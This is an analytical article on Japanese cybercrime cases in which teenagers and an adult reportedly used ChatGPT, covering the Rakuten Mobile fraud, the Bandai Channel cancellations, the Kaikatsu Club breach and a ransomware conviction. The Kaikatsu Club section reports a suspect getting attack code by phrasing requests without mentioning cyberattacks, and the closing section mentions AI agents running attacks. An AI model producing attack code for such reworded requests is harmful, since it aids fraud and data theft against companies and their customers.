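Police and newspapers agree that the boys used generative AI, identified as ChatGPT in nearly every press account, but disagree about what the boys used it for.

### What ChatGPT reportedly did

| Source | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|
| The Standard | The boys developed a program using ChatGPT, and this "AI programme" created the contracts |
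| NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン | The 16-year-old made the program himself with ChatGPT |
| The Japan Times | The 16-year-old led the development of a program that "used ChatGPT" |
| The Star | The boys created the program with generative AI, and also used ChatGPT to work more efficiently |
| Townsend | The boys used a home-made program, and ChatGPT improved efficiency |

Some of the disagreement is probably about wording. A program that "used ChatGPT" could be one that someone wrote with ChatGPT's help, or one that sends questions to ChatGPT while it runs. The first is much more likely here, because an order page has the same few fields every time and a program can fill them in without a chatbot. The phrase "AI programme" probably makes the software sound more advanced than it was.

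"Efficiency" is also vague, since it could mean that ChatGPT made the program run faster or that it helped the boys write it faster. The two versions in The Star come from a single editorial, and both could be true if the 16-year-old wrote some parts himself and asked ChatGPT for others.

The police have said very little publicly about ChatGPT's role in the fraud. The National Police Agency's annual report on cyber threats, published in March 2026, devotes a full column to the case. Most of it concerns the weak identity check, and one short sentence mentions that investigators also found misuse of generative AI. The report also has a separate chapter on AI with examples of Japanese suspects who used it, but the Rakuten Mobile case isn't among them. Its absence suggests that investigators didn't think ChatGPT made the fraud possible, but this is weak evidence, because the agency may simply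 have wanted to avoid describing the case twice.

### Which steps needed AI

Most of the scheme did not need AI. The boys allegedly bought the passwords and sold the lines through online contacts, and the additional-line rule was Rakuten Mobile's own. An ordinary text search can pick out one company's logins from 3.3 billion pairs.

The boys' program handled the remaining steps, the logins and the orders. Of these, the three teenagers could have done the orders by hand. If each took five minutes, the roughly 14 orders a day would have taken a little over an hour.

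Finding logins that worked was the bigger job. Nobody has published how many pairs of IDs and passwords the boys tried, but if it was 100,000 and each attempt took ten seconds, one person would have needed about 280 hours to try them all by hand. A program can run overnight, so automation probably mattered a great deal to the scale of the fraud.

Automation doesn't require AI, though. Criminals were using programs to try leaked passwords on login pages years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone who can't write such a program can get one from someone else, as the 17-year-old arrested in March 2025 did when he obtained the boys' program.

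ChatGPT was about a year old when the scheme allegedly began in late 2023. It could write short programs and explain error messages, but the user still had to run the code, notice what went wrong and ask again. Without this help, a beginner might never have got the program working, while an experienced programmer might have needed only a few more evenings.

How much ChatGPT mattered therefore depends on how skilled the 16-year-old was, which the press accounts do not describe. The Star credits the suspects with "advanced skills" in an editorial, but its only evidence is the scheme itself.

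His conversations with ChatGPT would largely settle the question, because they would show whether he asked for a whole program or for help with a few faulty lines. Dated drafts of the code would show whether he had a working version before he used ChatGPT, and older programs on his computer would show what he could do without it. Police seized phones and computers, so they may well have some of this material, but none of it is public. Neither The Japan Times nor The Star quotes OpenAI or any expert who had examined the program.

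### The Bandai Channel cancellations

A later case shows how much a phrase like "made with ChatGPT" can leave out. On 6 July 2026 Tokyo police announced the arrest of a 15-year-old from Saitama over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. He allegedly cancelled 46,812 customers' accounts on the evening of 4 November 2025.

Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that the boy used ChatGPT "to create a malicious program". Antoniuk, in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, also writes that he used ChatGPT to develop a program to automate the attacks. But The Asahi Shimbun quotes the boy as saying he had written the source code for the cancellations himself. He said it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT and finished the program in a different programming language.

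He had also found the flaw himself by analysing the data that passed between his computer and the service. According to Jiji Press, he had been programming since about the fourth year of elementary school. If his account is accurate, he could have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, though more slowly.

Speed still mattered, because a slower program would have given the company more time to react before it lost so many customers. The cancellations took less than four hours, at a rate of about 200 accounts a minute. The company blocked his access, but he allegedly got around the block by changing his IP address, the number that identifies a connection, about 30 times. The operator suspended the service for more than a month.

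The 16-year-old in the Rakuten Mobile case may have used ChatGPT in much the same way. Reports that he "made" the program with ChatGPT and reports that it improved efficiency are both consistent with this, but also with his not being able to program at all.

### The internet cafe breach

In the Kaikatsu Club case, police describe a larger role for ChatGPT. They believe the 17-year-old from Osaka used it to create and modify the program that took the cafe chain's membership data in January 2025. Adnkronos reports that police think he got usable answers by not mentioning cyberattacks directly in his requests.

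That suggests ChatGPT's safeguards hindered him a little but didn't stop him. It also suggests that he knew what he was doing, because a person has to understand an attack program well to ask for it in harmless words. He had learned programming in elementary school and won an award in a cybersecurity competition, and he told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun.

Other people could then use his program. According to *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*, it circulated in a group chat on social media, and investigators suspect that several others may have taken part in the attack, including a boy then in the sixth year of elementary school. In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old who allegedly sent more than 7.24 million commands to the cafe chain's server. He denies parts of the allegations. He too was self-taught, and had once finished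 third in a cybersecurity competition. Police had already arrested him in June over an eSIM taken out in 2024 in another person's name.

A finished program may lower the barrier to crime more than a chatbot does. A sixth-grader who receives one in a group chat doesn't need to know how to write it or how to talk an AI into writing it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Rakuten Mobile program.

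### A conviction in Tokyo

The best evidence that AI can help someone without much technical background comes from an adult's case. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old unemployed man from Kawasaki on suspicion of making a computer virus. He had allegedly questioned several generative AI systems in March 2023 and combined their answers, according to The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). The program could encrypt a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency.

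The Tokyo District Court found him guilty in October 2024 and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. According to press reports relayed in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024), he was the first person convicted in Japan of a crime involving generative AI.

The man said he wanted to make easy money from ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. He also reportedly said, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI" (Dissent, 2024, *Japan Man Arrested for Creating Virus Using Generative AI Systems*). According to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), prosecutors told the court that he had used an unofficial version of ChatGPT.

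Trend Micro, a security company, calls the case symbolic because the man had no job history in IT, and takes this as a sign that people without expertise can now make malicious programs. But having no job history in IT does not necessarily mean that he lacked expertise. The teenagers in the Bandai Channel and Kaikatsu Club cases also had little or no career in IT, and they were good programmers. The man's remark about asking AI is better evidence, since it suggests that he relied on the chatbots for knowledge he lacked.

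The conviction was for making the program. It doesn't establish that an amateur with a chatbot could have carried out a successful ransomware attack, which also requires getting into a victim's network and collecting the payment.

### Young people and unauthorized access

Commentators often place the Rakuten Mobile boys in a wider trend of teenage hackers. In 2024, police caught 259 people for unauthorized access. According to Miyagi Prefectural Police's *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025), 72 of them were aged 14 to 19, including 39 high school and 17 junior high school students. Another 105 were in their twenties.

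The teenagers' share of those caught then grew from 28% in 2024 to 40% in the first half of 2025. Police caught 123 people in those six months, 49 of them aged 14 to 19, according to a leaflet from the Hyogo Prefectural Police. At that pace, police would catch about 98 teenagers in the full year. In February 2026 the National Police Agency said the number of juveniles caught for this offence was rising.

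AI may have contributed to this, but it is hard to tell from the figures, which are small enough for a few group arrests to shift them. The three Rakuten Mobile boys and the 17-year-old who used their program presumably make up four of the 49.

Other kinds of youth crime were rising too. The number of juveniles caught for Penal Code offences, which include theft and assault but not unauthorized access, grew for the fourth year in a row in 2025, while the rate among adults stayed roughly flat. The increase began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

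Most young offenders also use methods that don't require a chatbot. According to the Aichi Prefectural Police, offenders exploited weak or badly kept passwords in 55% of the 2023 cases involving people in their teens and twenties, and more than 60% of the cases involved social media accounts. A teenager who guesses a classmate's password and reads her messages counts as one offender in these statistics, and so does one who runs millions of stolen logins through a program.

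Police recorded 6,312 incidents in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, up from 2,200 in 2022, according to an annual notice from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and two other bodies. The count includes cases in which no one was caught. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the rise, because it doesn't cover who was responsible or what tools they had. People under 30 made up 68% of those caught in both 2023 and 2024, so there was no sudden influx of young offenders between those two years.

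Police publish breakdowns of unauthorized access cases by the offender's age and occupation, the method and the type of service, but not by use of AI. They could probably add this, since the National Police Agency has counted AI use in cases involving sexualized images of real children, another offence in which many suspects are school students. It recorded 114 such cases in 2025 and found that generative AI had been involved in 24.

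### Who should do what

NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン makes the fullest argument that AI is changing youth crime. It says minors still mostly commit prank-level offences online, but generative AI and other new technology have made cybercrime easier, and more teenagers now make large sums. Its analysts also blame the division of labour among cybercriminals, and the videos and social media posts where young people can learn methods.

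The division of labour explains the Rakuten Mobile case better than AI does. One stranger sold the boys the passwords and others bought the lines, so the boys didn't have to steal passwords or run scams with the lines themselves. They only had to use the passwords to obtain the lines. ChatGPT may have helped with that step, but there would have been little money in it without people selling passwords and buying lines. NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン sells security services, so it has some interest in describing the threat as growing, although its main recommendation in this case is more teaching of online ethics.

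An editorial in The Star, originally from the Yomiuri newspaper, calls on Rakuten Mobile and other carriers to check again for gaps in their defences against fraudulent contracts. It also wants schools and parents to teach children how to handle digital technology, and notes that many more of the new textbooks for first-year high school students cover the risks of generative AI. It adds that young people who misuse such skills would have to be held strictly responsible.

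The argument for fixing the identity check is stronger, because the fix works whether a chatbot, a teenager or a professional wrote the program.

The effect of teaching is harder to assess. Lessons on the risks of AI would probably have taught the Kaikatsu Club and Bandai Channel suspects little new about the technology, though they might have thought less about the consequences. The 15-year-old in the Bandai Channel case said he bore the company no grudge and acted because there were many accounts he could log into. NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン points out that better computing lessons may give more students skills they can misuse, and argues that ethics teaching has to grow faster than technical teaching.

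Some police forces already warn against acting on this kind of curiosity. In their leaflet, the Hyogo Prefectural Police give the example of someone who has built a fake website with AI and wants to see whether anyone falls for it. They warn that this is a phishing offence punishable by up to a year in prison or a ¥500,000 fine, and urge readers not to do things just because they can.

### The AI law and later plans

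Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025, three months after the arrests. The law is meant to promote AI while responding to its risks, and it contains no penalties for people who use AI to commit crimes. Existing laws reduce the need for such penalties. Unauthorized access and computer fraud are crimes whether or not the offender used a chatbot, and the man in Kawasaki was convicted of the existing offence of making a computer virus.

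On 23 December 2025, the cabinet approved two documents that address the criminal misuse of AI. The AI Basic Plan, drawn up under the new law, covers police use of AI and the response to crimes that exploit it. The Cybersecurity Strategy calls for better investigative and technical skills to deal with such crimes. According to the National Police Agency, the prime minister also ordered a major expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body set up in 2024, and the police take part in its discussions on how to test AI systems for safety.

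Police also use AI. In 2025 they used it to find social media posts that appeared to recruit people for crimes, and replied with 6,829 warnings. Since February 2026 they have used generative AI to help identify phishing sites.

The agency worries more broadly about attacks in which AI does far more than help with the code. It cites a private company's report that a state-backed group had used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to run nearly every stage of a cyberattack. It also analysed a malicious program from July 2025 that used a generative AI service to write its attack commands once it was on a victim's computer, instead of containing them from the start.
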